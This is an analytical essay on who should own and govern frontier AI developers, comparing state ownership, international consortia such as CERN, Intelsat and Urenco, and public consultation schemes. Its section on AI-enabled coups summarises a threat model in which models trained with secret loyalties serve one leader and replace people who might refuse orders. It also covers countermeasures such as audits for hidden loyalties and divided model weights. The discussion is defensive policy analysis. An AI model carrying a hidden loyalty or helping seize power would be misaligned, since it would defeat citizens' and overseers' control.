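Differences between countries matter at least as much as the difference between public and private ownership. The International Monetary Fund's *Fiscal Monitor* of April 2020, which used data from about a million firms in 109 countries, found that state-owned enterprises were on average a third less productive than private ones. State-owned enterprises in countries with little perceived corruption were more than three times as productive as those in countries with severe perceived corruption. Richer countries have less corruption and more productive firms of every kind, so low corruption cannot explain the whole gap.

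Norway's separation of oil company, regulator and policymaker does not work everywhere. *Exporting the "Norwegian Model"* (Mark Thurber, David Hults and Patrick Heller, 2011) studied ten oil-producing countries and found that it worked where a country had both capable institutions and strong political competition. Where officials lacked expertise, a separate regulator could not control the company, and the country might do better to keep all three functions together until it had trained enough people. Few governments employ many people who understand frontier AI as well as the developers do, so a new AI regulator could be legally independent but still rely on the company for its knowledge.

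*The Proper Scope of Government*, by Oliver Hart, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny (1997), offers a theory of when states should provide a service themselves. A contract cannot specify every aspect of quality, and a private owner keeps whatever it saves by cutting costs, so it will tend to cut quality that the contract does not protect. A public manager gains little from such savings, but also little from inventing something better. State provision is therefore more attractive when hidden cost-cutting would do great harm, and private provision when innovation matters most. Both considerations apply to frontier AI, since nobody can write down in advance every test a safe model should pass, and the technology changes every few months.

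Public ownership does not reliably make an organisation more careful. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) compared public and private facilities in the United States, including power plants and water utilities. The public facilities broke clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to be penalised for it. A public utility may find it harder to raise money for repairs, and taxpayers bear the fines it receives. An agency that supervised a state-owned AI developer might be similarly reluctant to penalise it.

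The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, addresses these problems in its non-binding *Guidelines on Corporate Governance of State-Owned Enterprises*, last revised in 2024. The guidelines advise governments to state why they own each company, separate ownership from regulation, choose directors on merit, leave daily management to the company and publish audited accounts. Norway follows most of this advice, and Petrobras in the 2000s shows why the advice on directors matters.

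### Chinese developers: small stakes and strong commands

The Chinese state often owns very little of the companies it can command. In 2021 a firm linked to China's internet regulator bought 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, which makes the Doubao chatbot, and received the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors. In 2023 a similar investor took 1% of a media subsidiary of Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models. These stakes are golden shares, which give their holder a veto or the right to appoint directors that a stake of that size would not normally carry. Municipal and other state funds own larger minority stakes in Zhipu, a developer that grew out of Tsinghua University. DeepSeek had no known state shareholder when it became famous in January 2025.

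The government has much the same legal authority over all four. Under rules that took effect in August 2023, companies whose public AI services could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. In November 2020 regulators used powers that did not depend on state ownership to halt the share sale of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to begin. Curtis Milhaupt and Wentong Zheng argued in *Beyond Ownership* (2015) that, because the state has such power over private firms too, the line between state-owned and private companies reveals little about who controls a large Chinese firm.

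The Chinese Communist Party's rules call for a party organisation in any company where at least three members work, and company law requires firms to support its activities. In state-owned enterprises, the party committee discusses major decisions before the board does, and the same person is usually both party secretary and chairman. Committees in private companies seldom have that formal right, but the party can use them to gather information and influence managers. Outsiders cannot tell how often a party committee has changed a decision about an AI model.

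The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can be misleading. A formal takeover of DeepSeek by the Chinese state would change who receives the company's profits more than whose orders it has to obey.

### Abu Dhabi and Saudi Arabia

In the Gulf, the same people often own the AI companies and run the government. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed, the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates and a brother of its president, chairs G42, Abu Dhabi's main AI company. He also chairs MGX, a state-backed fund that has invested in OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic. Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund set up the AI company Humain in May 2025. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who is also the prime minister, chairs both the fund and the company. Neither country has an elected legislature that can dismiss its rulers, so citizens cannot use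 elections to hold these companies' owners accountable, as Norwegian voters can with Equinor.

The US government restrains these companies in some respects because they want American chips. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024, it received a board seat, and the US and Emirati governments endorsed a set of security commitments. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips if they met security and reporting conditions. These conditions protect American interests in the technology but give Emirati and Saudi citizens no say in how it is used.

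Gulf funds profit from their stakes in American developers but do not control the companies, though they may still influence them because developers need money. In a leaked 2025 memo about raising money in the Gulf, Dario Amodei wrote that it was hard to run a business on the principle that no "bad person" should ever benefit from its success.

| Company | State ownership | What the state can command |
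|---|---|---|
| ByteDance | 1% of its main Chinese subsidiary | One of the subsidiary's three directors; wide powers under Chinese law |
| G42 | A state fund is among the shareholders | The national security adviser is the chairman |
| Humain | Controlled by the Saudi sovereign fund | The prime minister is the chairman |
| Intel | 9.9% when the US bought its stake | Little, because the government must usually vote with the board |
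| US Steel | One golden share | A presidential veto over plant closures and other decisions |

### American stakes in Intel and US Steel

In August 2025 the Trump administration converted $8.9 billion in grants to the chipmaker Intel into a 9.9% stake in the company. The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) reports that the government has also taken stakes in miners and quantum computing companies, often in return for money originally meant to come without such conditions.

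One share in US Steel gives the president far more authority. Japan's Nippon Steel agreed to the share in June 2025 to win approval for buying US Steel. The president can veto moving the company's headquarters, transferring production abroad or closing a plant early, and can appoint a director. That September US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its plant in Granite City, Illinois. It dropped the plan after Lutnick, the commerce secretary, told the company that the administration would use its veto.

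The intervention protected about 800 workers, but it also shows how a government can use a golden share to serve voters in a particular town, just as Pennsylvania's attorney general served local voters at Hershey. A similar share in an AI developer could let a president block the release of a dangerous model, but it could as easily let him block the company's move to another state. The share itself would not require him to use it for safety.

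These arrangements also mix the roles that Norway separated. The federal government owns shares in Intel, sets tariffs on its imports and controls its exports. Intel warned investors that the stake might harm its business abroad, where it earns about three-quarters of its revenue.

### Proposals for a public stake in AI developers

In June 2026 Donald Trump suggested giving Americans a "partnership" in the AI companies (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie*). *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that no legal mechanism existed for this. Intel had federal grants that the government could exchange for shares, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic raise most of their money privately. Sam Altman has suggested that the leading developers give 5% of their equity to an American sovereign fund, according to the Financial Times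 report that Moon (2026) summarises in *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake*. At the offering price, 5% of Anthropic would be worth about $75 billion, but the fund could not use those shares to elect a director against the founders' wishes.

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would impose a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in shares. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a fund would hold the shares and pay dividends to the public. A seven-member commission would vote the shares to "block decisions that hurt the American people". The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list supplied by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them.

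Under Anthropic's present charter, half of its Class A shares would carry only about 25% of the general votes, and none in the election of the four directors its trust appoints. Even with half of all votes, the commission could block shareholder resolutions but not a product launch, which a board or chief executive normally approves. Its influence over safety would depend on how many directors it could elect. Because it would hold half of the shares in every large developer, it might be more willing than an ordinary investor to let one fall behind.

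Others want the state to own developers outright. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* proposes turning both companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good, with product work kept separate from running data centres. Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, calls for expropriation without bailing out the owners. Ackerman complains partly that a dangerous industry is embedding itself in the security state. Nationalisation would make the industry part of that state, unless Congress also kept the new agency away from the military.

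### Whether the state is a better owner

Supporters of state control argue first that if AI comes to affect everyone's work and safety, people whom voters can remove should decide how it develops. *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* (Wilkins and Tucker, 2026) defends public stakes for their "civic dividends" as well as for the money. A government can also offer a laboratory better protection from foreign spies than a company can buy, and it does not have to satisfy investors each quarter.

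The claim about profit is the weakest of the three. Norway expects companies that compete in a market to earn a return, and Axios describes Trump's interest in AI shares as that of a dealmaker looking for profit. A fund that paid dividends would also give citizens a financial reason to dislike delays. The claim about legitimacy depends on whether voters can use the chain of accountability between them and the company. Brazilian voters could not use it against a scheme they did not know about.

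Free-market critics object to state shareholdings on political as well as economic grounds. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* treats Trump's and Sanders's proposals as versions of the same idea. Ma (2026) reports that David Sacks, Trump's former adviser on AI, also warned against federal stakes. Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* that such proposals follow a pattern, because every major technological revolution has brought calls for central control in the name of safety or jobs. That history is a reason for suspicion, but governments did take control of nuclear weapons, which few people would prefer to see sold on a market.

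### The danger of AI-enabled coups

A more serious objection is that state ownership could give very few people control of decisive AI. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups* that anyone who seizes a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the government running. When Soviet hardliners tried to take power in August 1991, elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within days. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers, analysts and officials would remove this protection, because whoever controlled them would no longer need people who might refuse.

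Davidson and colleagues describe three developments that would make such a coup easier. A leader could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone with access to training could give models a secret loyalty, which they would keep after the army or civil service had adopted them. A small group could also have sole use of AI that is far better than anyone else's at strategy, hacking or designing weapons. A company's chief executive could plant secret loyalties too, so the danger is not limited to government projects. But a state already has an army and police force, and a president who also controlled the only advanced developer would need fewer accomplices than an executive would.

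Nobody has carried out such a coup, so the case is based on past coups and AI's growing capabilities. It is strongest if one project has a long lead and governments let AI systems command weapons. It is weaker if several developers' systems remain similarly capable, because a legislature, a court or a rival company could then use one to detect and resist the attempt.

They therefore propose that developers train models to refuse to help anyone seize power illegally, have outside experts audit them for hidden loyalties, and guard against tampering by their own senior staff. They also propose that governments require military AI to obey the law instead of any individual, buy from more than one developer, and give legislators and courts access to capable AI too. A government that merged OpenAI and Anthropic into one agency would lose the protection of having several suppliers. Sanders's proposal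 would leave the companies separate but give a single seven-member commission a large block of votes in all of them.

### The delay test

Suppose a state-owned developer has finished its model and the safety team asks for the two-quarter delay, which would cost $4 billion in revenue.

If a country with independent courts and a free press owned 67% of the developer, as Norway does of Equinor, the board would decide whether to delay the release. The directors would weigh the delay mainly by its effect on the company's value, as Alphabet's would. A minister who disagreed could not simply order them to decide otherwise. The state could pass a resolution at a general meeting, but a listed Norwegian company must normally give 21 days' notice of a meeting, and the company could release the model before then. A safety regulator in a different ministry could act sooner if parliament had given it the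 power to stop a launch and the staff to assess one.

The government itself might want the early release, perhaps to reach a budget target or keep up with a foreign rival. With two-thirds of the votes, it could eventually overcome the board's resistance. Safety staff could go to the Auditor General, a newspaper or an opposition politician, and the minister would have to defend the decision in parliament, which could embarrass the government into waiting. If everyone kept quiet, the Auditor General might report on the matter a year or two after the release, as happened with Equinor's American losses.

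In a country without independent courts or a free press, the ruler would settle the question. A ruler who shared the safety team's worries could impose the delay the same day, without risking a shareholder lawsuit or defeat in an election. The $4 billion would hardly matter to Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund, which has assets of more than $900 billion. If the ruler wanted the model, the team would have nobody to appeal to, and an engineer who spoke to a journalist might go to prison. The delay could also apply only to the public. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services offered to the public, so a developer could hold back its chatbot for six months while the security services used the model behind it.

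## International consortia: CERN, Intelsat and proposals for a joint AI project

When several governments own a laboratory or company together, each needs the others' consent, which makes it harder for one ruler or minister to use the organisation to serve a national interest. Joint ownership also puts more steps between voters and managers, because citizens elect a government that sends a delegate to sit among many others. People who want countries to develop advanced AI together often cite the physics laboratory CERN or the satellite operator Intelsat. The founders of CERN and Intelsat divided votes in very different ways.

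### CERN: one vote for each state

Twelve European states founded CERN in 1954 to build particle accelerators that few of them could have afforded alone. It now has 25 member states. Under CERN's *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), a council of government delegates runs the organisation, and each state has one vote however much it pays. Contributions depend on national income, averaged over three years. Germany pays about a fifth of the budget, and the smallest members pay well under 1%.

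CERN's member states decide ordinary matters by a simple majority of those voting. Approving the budget requires two-thirds of those voting. Starting a new programme or appointing or dismissing the director-general requires two-thirds of all members. New members need unanimous approval, and an amendment to the convention takes effect only after every member has accepted it in writing.

The convention also forbids CERN's staff to take instructions from any government. CERN may not do military work and must publish its results or otherwise make them generally available. In 1993 it made the software behind the World Wide Web, which Tim Berners-Lee had invented there, free for anyone to use.

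CERN's member states can accept equal votes more easily because its research gives them little to fight over. No army or company gains much from being first to learn the mass of a particle. An AI laboratory's results would be valuable to both, and a duty to publish them would make even a dangerous model available to everyone.

### Intelsat: votes in proportion to use

In the early 1960s the United States led the world in communications satellites and could have built a global system alone. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), a study by the Oxford research organisation Forethought, explains why the country chose to work with partners. The Kennedy administration wanted a quick success against the Soviet Union and influence in developing countries. It also expected the telephone company AT&T would otherwise build a monopoly serving mainly rich countries. In 1962 Congress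 created a private company, Comsat, to set up the system with other countries.

Intelsat's members signed a temporary agreement in August 1964, which the UK government published as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966). Each member's quota, based on forecasts of its international telephone traffic, set its share of the costs, ownership and votes. Comsat, which represented the United States and managed the system, had 61%, Britain had 8.4%, and France and West Germany had 6.1% each. (Forethought gives the American share as 60.1%, but the agreement's annex has 61.0%.) Comsat therefore owed $122 million of the estimated $200 million cost.

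Comsat, the largest member, could win an ordinary vote by itself. For fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, the budget and large contracts, a proposal's supporters needed a combined share of the vote at least 12.5 percentage points larger than Comsat's, so Comsat needed allies such as Britain and France. If the members had still not agreed after 60 days, a margin of 8.5 points was enough for some of these decisions. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5% of the vote, so with their support Comsat could then pass those decisions even if all of Western Europe objected.

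### The same vote under both rules

Suppose five countries, A to E, have 55%, 18%, 13%, 9% and 5% of the group's combined national income, and the same shares of its telephone traffic. They all attend a meeting and disagree.

| Rule | Who can decide an ordinary matter | Who can pass a major decision | Who can block a major decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | Any three members | Any four members | Any two members |
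| Intelsat in 1964 | A alone | A with B, A with C, or A with both D and E | A alone, or B and C with either D or E |

Under CERN's rule, C, D and E could outvote A and B on an ordinary matter, even though A and B pay 73% of the costs. D and E, which pay only 14%, could block a new programme. Under Intelsat's rule, a major decision needs 67.5% of the votes, so A, with 55%, would need another 12.5 points. Either B or C could supply them. D's 9% would be too little at first, but enough after 60 days on matters to which the lower margin applied. B, C, D and E together could not pass anything that A opposed.

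A country that supplies most of the money and technology has little reason to accept CERN's rule. Intelsat's rule gives such a country a reason to join but leaves its partners with limited ability to restrain it.

### How the American majority shrank

European governments accepted American control of Intelsat in 1964 partly because the United States promised to renegotiate later, when both sides expected Europe to be stronger. Under the temporary agreement, countries that joined later could hold no more than 17% in total, which kept the share held by Comsat, the American member, above 50%.

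The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation* (1971), which set INTELSAT's permanent terms, took effect in 1973. No member of the board of governors could cast more than 40% of the votes, and the other governors shared any excess equally. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. The United States could still block most proposals, but the rest of the board could overrule it if no more than two other governors took its side. Each state had one vote in a separate assembly that considered general policy.

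Ownership shares in Intelsat were based on use, so the American share kept falling as other countries made more calls. By 1999 it was about 22%, according to *Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005).

Poorer countries had few votes on the board, but the agreement helped them in other ways. Intelsat had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service, even on routes with little traffic. Five or more small members from one region could share a governor, however little they had invested. By 2000 Intelsat served 214 countries and territories, some of which had no other international carrier.

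### Why Intelsat became a private company

In November 1984 President Reagan decided that the United States needed satellite systems to compete with Intelsat. Two months later all of Intelsat's 109 members except the United States passed a resolution urging members not to take part in any such system between America and Europe. American regulators still licensed a competitor, PanAmSat, which launched its first satellite in 1988. The 1971 agreement let members object to a rival system that would cause Intelsat significant economic harm, but Katkin doubts that they could have enforced a veto.

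Fibre-optic cables also began to carry transatlantic calls in 1988, often at lower cost. By 1999 Intelsat owned fewer than 20 of the more than 200 commercial satellites in geostationary orbit. Competitors complained that it paid no tax and that nobody could sue it. GAO's *Telecommunications* (2004) also reports that Intelsat's own managers complained that decisions among more than 140 members took too long for a fast-changing market.

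Intelsat's members decided in 1999 to privatise it. Congress then passed a law that would have closed much of the American market to Intelsat unless it privatised on terms Congress approved. In July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company, and in January 2005 investors bought the fleet for $5 billion. A small treaty organisation remained to make sure the company kept serving countries that depended on it, at rates no higher than before. The organisation has no satellites and relies on contracts and law. Katkin judged the risk to those countries remote.

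The United States had only a minority of the votes during these disputes, but it prevailed largely because it could license Intelsat's competitors and controlled access to the largest market. Similarly, members of an AI consortium might be unable to restrain a government that licensed a rival developer at home, even with careful voting rules.

### Urenco: sharing a dangerous technology

The design of a gas centrifuge, which can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs, is a more dangerous secret than any that CERN or Intelsat had to guard. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in the Treaty of Almelo to develop centrifuges together. The treaty took effect in July 1971, according to the UK government's *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process* (1970). Urenco, the company they set up, says a Joint Committee of the three governments supervises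 its technology and enrichment work to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The British and Dutch governments each own a third of Urenco, and two German energy companies own the rest. Managers run the business, while the committee deals with matters such as secrecy and exports.

The three countries separated the use of centrifuges from the knowledge of how to make them. WISE International, an anti-nuclear campaign group, says the 1970 treaty led to one company to enrich uranium and another to develop and produce the centrifuges. When the UK government published the 2005 Treaty of Cardiff, Urenco and the French company Areva each owned half of the present manufacturer. According to the treaty text, Areva wanted centrifuges for purposes other than making weapons-grade uranium. It received them as "black boxes", which it could operate without learning their design. Members of an AI project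 could likewise use a model through a controlled connection without having its weights, the numbers that training produces and that are needed to run a copy.

Despite a treaty between three friendly governments, Urenco's precautions failed early on. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer, worked for a Dutch Urenco subcontractor from 1972 to 1975. He helped translate secret centrifuge designs and took copies home to Pakistan, which used the technology to make nuclear weapons. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan still needed years to build working centrifuges, whereas someone who stole a model's weights could run the model as soon as they had enough computers.

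### The several meanings of "CERN for AI"

In 2017, the psychologist Gary Marcus called in *The New York Times* for an international AI laboratory modelled on CERN. People have since used "CERN for AI" to describe institutions that have little in common.

In February 2025, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced a €20 billion plan to help pay for large European data centres, which she compared to CERN. Researchers and companies would share the computers, but governments would not jointly develop a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), by Lewis Ho and colleagues, proposed a joint laboratory for safety research. Its scientists would get computing power and access to companies' models, while the companies would continue developing them.

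The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposed something closer to a public competitor in *Building CERN for AI* (2025). European countries and close allies would pay for a laboratory that developed advanced, trustworthy AI itself, at a cost of €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years. It would be less open than CERN because it would have to protect its most sensitive work.

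Unlike these plans, *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023), by Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis, proposes to stop private companies from training more powerful models. A single secure institution would have the exclusive right to develop advanced AI, and its member states would ban everyone else from doing so. Companies could still build narrow systems, such as software that reads medical scans. Hausenloy and colleagues leave aside how to persuade governments to adopt the ban, which is the hardest part of the plan.

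### An Intelsat for AI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) is the most detailed of the plans and includes a draft treaty. Nine countries would found the project: five that already share intelligence (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) and four that are essential to the supply of advanced chips (the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea).

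The United States would have 52% of the equity in the joint AI project, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would go to countries that refrained from training frontier models without permission, half split equally and half by population. Later members and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, but only countries would vote.

The United States could settle most matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or whether to release its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. Any four founders could block a release that the United States wanted.

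The draft treaty, however, requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and omits the founders' separate vote. If companies bought the whole 23% and their non-voting shares were not counted, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%, and could take every major decision by itself. The founders' separate vote is thus the main legal protection against American control, and a final treaty would have to include it.

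Forethought adds physical protections. Each founder would keep part of the encrypted weights, and six would have to agree to unlock them. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches to shut down the data centres. Existing developers would work as contractors, and the project would own the models they built.

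| Proposal | Who would join | Who would vote | Who would hold the weights | Private developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared data centres | EU countries and companies | EU institutions and governments, on funding | Whoever trained the model | Continue, and may use the computers |
| Joint safety laboratory | Countries willing to fund research | Participating governments, on research | Mostly the companies | Continue, and give researchers access |
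| European public developer | European countries and close allies | Member governments | The laboratory | Continue as competitors |
| MAGIC | States that accept the ban | Member states collectively | The consortium | May build only narrow systems |
| Intelsat for AI | Nine founders, then other countries and companies | Countries, by equity | The founders, in encrypted parts | Become contractors or stop frontier training |

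### The objections

Consortia are slow, though they can start quickly. Intelsat's members signed their first agreement two years after Congress created Comsat, and the first satellite went up eight months later. It helped that Comsat had already ordered the satellite, few governments took part in the talks, and the negotiators postponed the hardest questions, which took another four years to settle. CERN's council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, and scientists first sent a beam around it in 2008. A joint AI project could hire an existing developer to avoid starting from nothing, but its governors would still have to agree on budgets and releases in an industry that produces new models every few months.

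Theft of the model weights becomes more likely as more countries and contractors take part. Dividing the encrypted weights would protect a stored copy, but a computer normally has to decrypt a model to run it, and someone with access to that computer might copy it then. Forethought proposes dividing them only if this is technically feasible. A joint project could still spend more on guarding one set of models than several competing companies do now.

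The United States would remain dominant under Forethought's plan. Forethought defends the 52% American share as necessary to get the country to join. The allies would have more bargaining power than they had over satellites, because American developers depend on Dutch chipmaking machines and on chips from Taiwan. That power might fade once the United States had enough chips. A foreign leader's off switch might also be useless if American troops had already taken over the data centre and disconnected the switch.

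The nine founders have about 9% of the world's population. Forethought concedes that this is unrepresentative and unjust, but thinks a small group may be the only feasible way to get any international control. India, the most populous country, would receive roughly 1% of the equity unless it bought more. Only countries that supplied more than 1% of the investment would get seats on the governing board, so most governments would receive some money but have no say in decisions. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, would not be a founder, in the hope that this would make China more willing to join.

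Intelsat served many countries that had little power over it. But the United States had wanted their goodwill during the Cold War, and it became less interested in the arrangement once the Cold War ended. Countries outside an AI project would need rights they could still enforce after the founders no longer needed their support.

Forethought wants the project to have at least a temporary monopoly because a developer without competitors would be freer to stop and investigate a problem. But customers would have nowhere else to go, and no rival could expose the project's mistakes. A monopoly also carries the danger of concentrated power that Davidson and colleagues describe. Competition with Intelsat lowered prices, and Intelsat's rule of equal rates extended the savings to poor countries. A monopoly also lasts only while members enforce it against their own companies, and the United States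 declined to do this for Intelsat.

In late 2026, governments were discussing much more modest measures, which concerned rules for existing AI developers and would not create a shared one. The Paris Call, which six countries and ten companies signed in November, promises outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Britain's proposed Manchester Compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks, as the UK Prime Minister's Office explained in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

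### The delay test

Suppose a joint developer has finished a model and its safety team asks for the two-quarter delay, which would cost $4 billion in revenue. The outcome depends largely on whether the members have to vote to release the model or to hold it back.

At a laboratory with CERN's rules, the director-general could wait while the council considered the request. If the council treated the release as an ordinary matter, a simple majority could require it. The duty to make results available would also be a reason for release, and members could remove that duty only by unanimous agreement.

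Forethought's plan requires a vote to release a model, so the default is delay. The United States alone, or any four founders, could block a release. If members shared the lost revenue in proportion to their equity, the United States would lose about $2.1 billion. An average smaller founder, with 1.9% of the equity, would lose about $75 million, so delay would cost little for the countries most likely to need it as a check on Washington. These countries could also hold up a safe model to win a data centre or a contract.

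If the ban on other developers worked, most customers would have to wait, and much of the $4 billion would arrive later. None of the private companies can count on customers waiting. If a member had secretly allowed a rival project, the customers might leave, and the other governments would face pressure to release the model early.

The safety team would probably work for a contractor, whose executives could reject the request before any government heard of it. A vote on deployment might also come too late, because Forethought's list of major decisions does not include using a finished model inside the project. The contractor could spend the six months building a more powerful model with it.

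## Citizens: public consultation, public ownership and the courts

An international project would put several layers of delegates between voters and decisions about AI. Some technology companies have involved the public more directly, by holding votes or asking people to help write their rules. Citizens can also own part of a company through a public fund, or take it to court. A consultation leaves the final decision with the company, but a court can order the company to stop an activity.

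### Facebook's referendums

In February 2009 Facebook changed its terms of use in a way that seemed to let it keep users' material indefinitely. It withdrew the change after protests and promised users a vote on future rules. According to DW's *Facebook to end user vote* (2012), a proposal would go to a vote if it drew more than 7,000 substantive comments, and the result would bind Facebook if more than 30% of active users took part.

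In the first vote, in April 2009, Facebook users chose between the company's new governing documents and the old ones. Facebook had about 200 million users, so a binding result needed about 60 million voters. The Los Angeles Times' *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009) reported that 0.32% of users had voted by the close, about three-quarters of them for the new documents. Facebook waived the threshold and adopted the new documents, a small concession because voters had chosen the version it preferred. Researchers quoted in ITPro's *Facebook vote confirms new terms despite low turnout* had already called the exercise "democracy theatre", designed to ward off criticism.

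In the second vote, in June 2012, about 87% of voters wanted to keep the existing rules. Only 342,632 of 900 million users, or 0.04%, took part, according to Silicon Republic's *Facebook vote gets low turnout, results ignored* (2012). Facebook had talked in 2009 of lowering the 30% turnout threshold but had not done so. This time it treated the result as advice and brought in its new rules.

That November Facebook proposed to abolish the votes. It told users that the system had rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality, according to AFP's *Facebook vote ends experiment with democracy* (2012). Users had a week in December to vote on the proposal. ABC News Radio's *Facebook Vote Ends, Along with Your Right to Vote on Facebook* (2012) reported a final tally of 589,141 against the changes and 79,731 in favour. The result would have been binding only if about 300 million users had voted,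 more than twice the turnout in that year's American presidential election, and Facebook ended the votes.

Indifference explains part of the low turnout. Facebook had emailed more than a billion people about the last vote, according to Talking Points Memo's *Facebook Emailed More Than 1B Users About Governance Vote*, and fewer than one in a thousand responded. But even users who cared had little reason to read two long legal documents when the threshold made the outcome almost certain. Facebook also wrote the options, set the threshold and kept the power to change the rules, which it used to end user voting. Swiss national referendums, by contrast, have no minimum turnout, and the government cannot abolish them just because it dislikes the results.

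### Asking the public to write a model's rules

Anthropic trains its Claude models partly by having a model criticise and revise its own answers according to a list of principles the company calls a constitution. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, asked about 1,000 Americans to draft such a list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes the experiment.

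The organisers recruited a group that roughly matched the adult population in age, gender, income and region. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, an online tool where people write short statements and vote on one another's. Polis grouped voters with similar opinions, and the organisers kept the statements that had broad support in every group. They then removed duplicates and reworded the rest as instructions a model could follow.

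About half of the ideas in the public's list also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more weight on objectivity and access for people with disabilities, and more often described behaviour to encourage than behaviour to avoid. Anthropic trained one model on each list. The two did equally well in tests of language and mathematics, and people who talked to them found them about equally helpful and harmless. The public's model showed less bias on a test covering nine social characteristics, such as age and disability. On contentious topics, it tended to recast the question in positive terms where the other model refused to answer.

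The experiment showed that a developer can train a model on principles from the public without a measurable loss of ability. It did so partly by leaving out statements that divided the participants, such as one that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty first. A government has to settle such questions, and so does a company whose model answers millions of people. The participants also had no say in whether Anthropic should build a more powerful model or when to release one.

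Anthropic decided what to do with the results. When it released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the project, on respect for disability rights. In January 2026 it replaced its list of principles with a much longer document written by its own staff, who had asked outside experts for comments.

Other developers have run similar exercises. In 2023 OpenAI paid for ten experiments in public input, at $100,000 each. In August 2025 it reported on a survey of more than 1,000 people worldwide about its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Respondents mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggested changes and rejected others. In October 2023 Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how chatbots should behave. None of these companies is known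 to have promised in advance to do what the participants wanted.

### Meta's Oversight Board

In 2020, Meta gave outsiders a limited power to overrule it when its Oversight Board began hearing appeals about posts on Facebook and Instagram. The members include lawyers, journalists and former politicians. Meta cannot take back the $130 million it put into a trust for the board in 2019 or the $150 million it added in 2022, but it can decline to add more.

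Meta chose the first four co-chairs of its Oversight Board, who then helped it choose the other early members. The board now proposes its own new members, and the trustees formally appoint them. The trustees can dismiss a member for breaking the code of conduct but not for a ruling Meta dislikes. Users can appeal to the board but can't vote on its members.

Meta must carry out the board's decision on a particular post unless doing so would break the law. It doesn't have to follow the board's policy recommendations, but it must respond to them publicly. In 2023, the board ordered Meta to remove a video in which Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, threatened his political opponents with violence. Meta had left the video up as newsworthy. The board also recommended that Meta suspend Hun Sen's accounts for six months. Meta removed the video but did not suspend the accounts.

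The board reported in 2023 that it had made 191 recommendations, and that Meta had fully or partly carried out, or made progress on, about two-thirds of them. That is a respectable record for an adviser, but the figure includes unfinished work and gives a small change to an explanatory page the same weight as a major reform. The board also decides very few of the cases sent to it. In 2022 it received nearly 1.3 million appeals and published twelve decisions.

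Meta can still change its policies without asking the board first. In January 2025 it ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech. In April the board complained that Meta had announced the changes "hastily". A board with the same powers over a chatbot could make the developer correct one answer but could not stop it from releasing the next model.

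### A model that the public built

If citizens owned the model, they would not have to persuade a company. In September 2025 EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technology universities, released the Apertus model with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. They trained it on a public supercomputer, using about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from more than 1,000 languages. They published its weights, its training code and the methods they used to assemble the data. Anyone can inspect the model, change it or run a copy.

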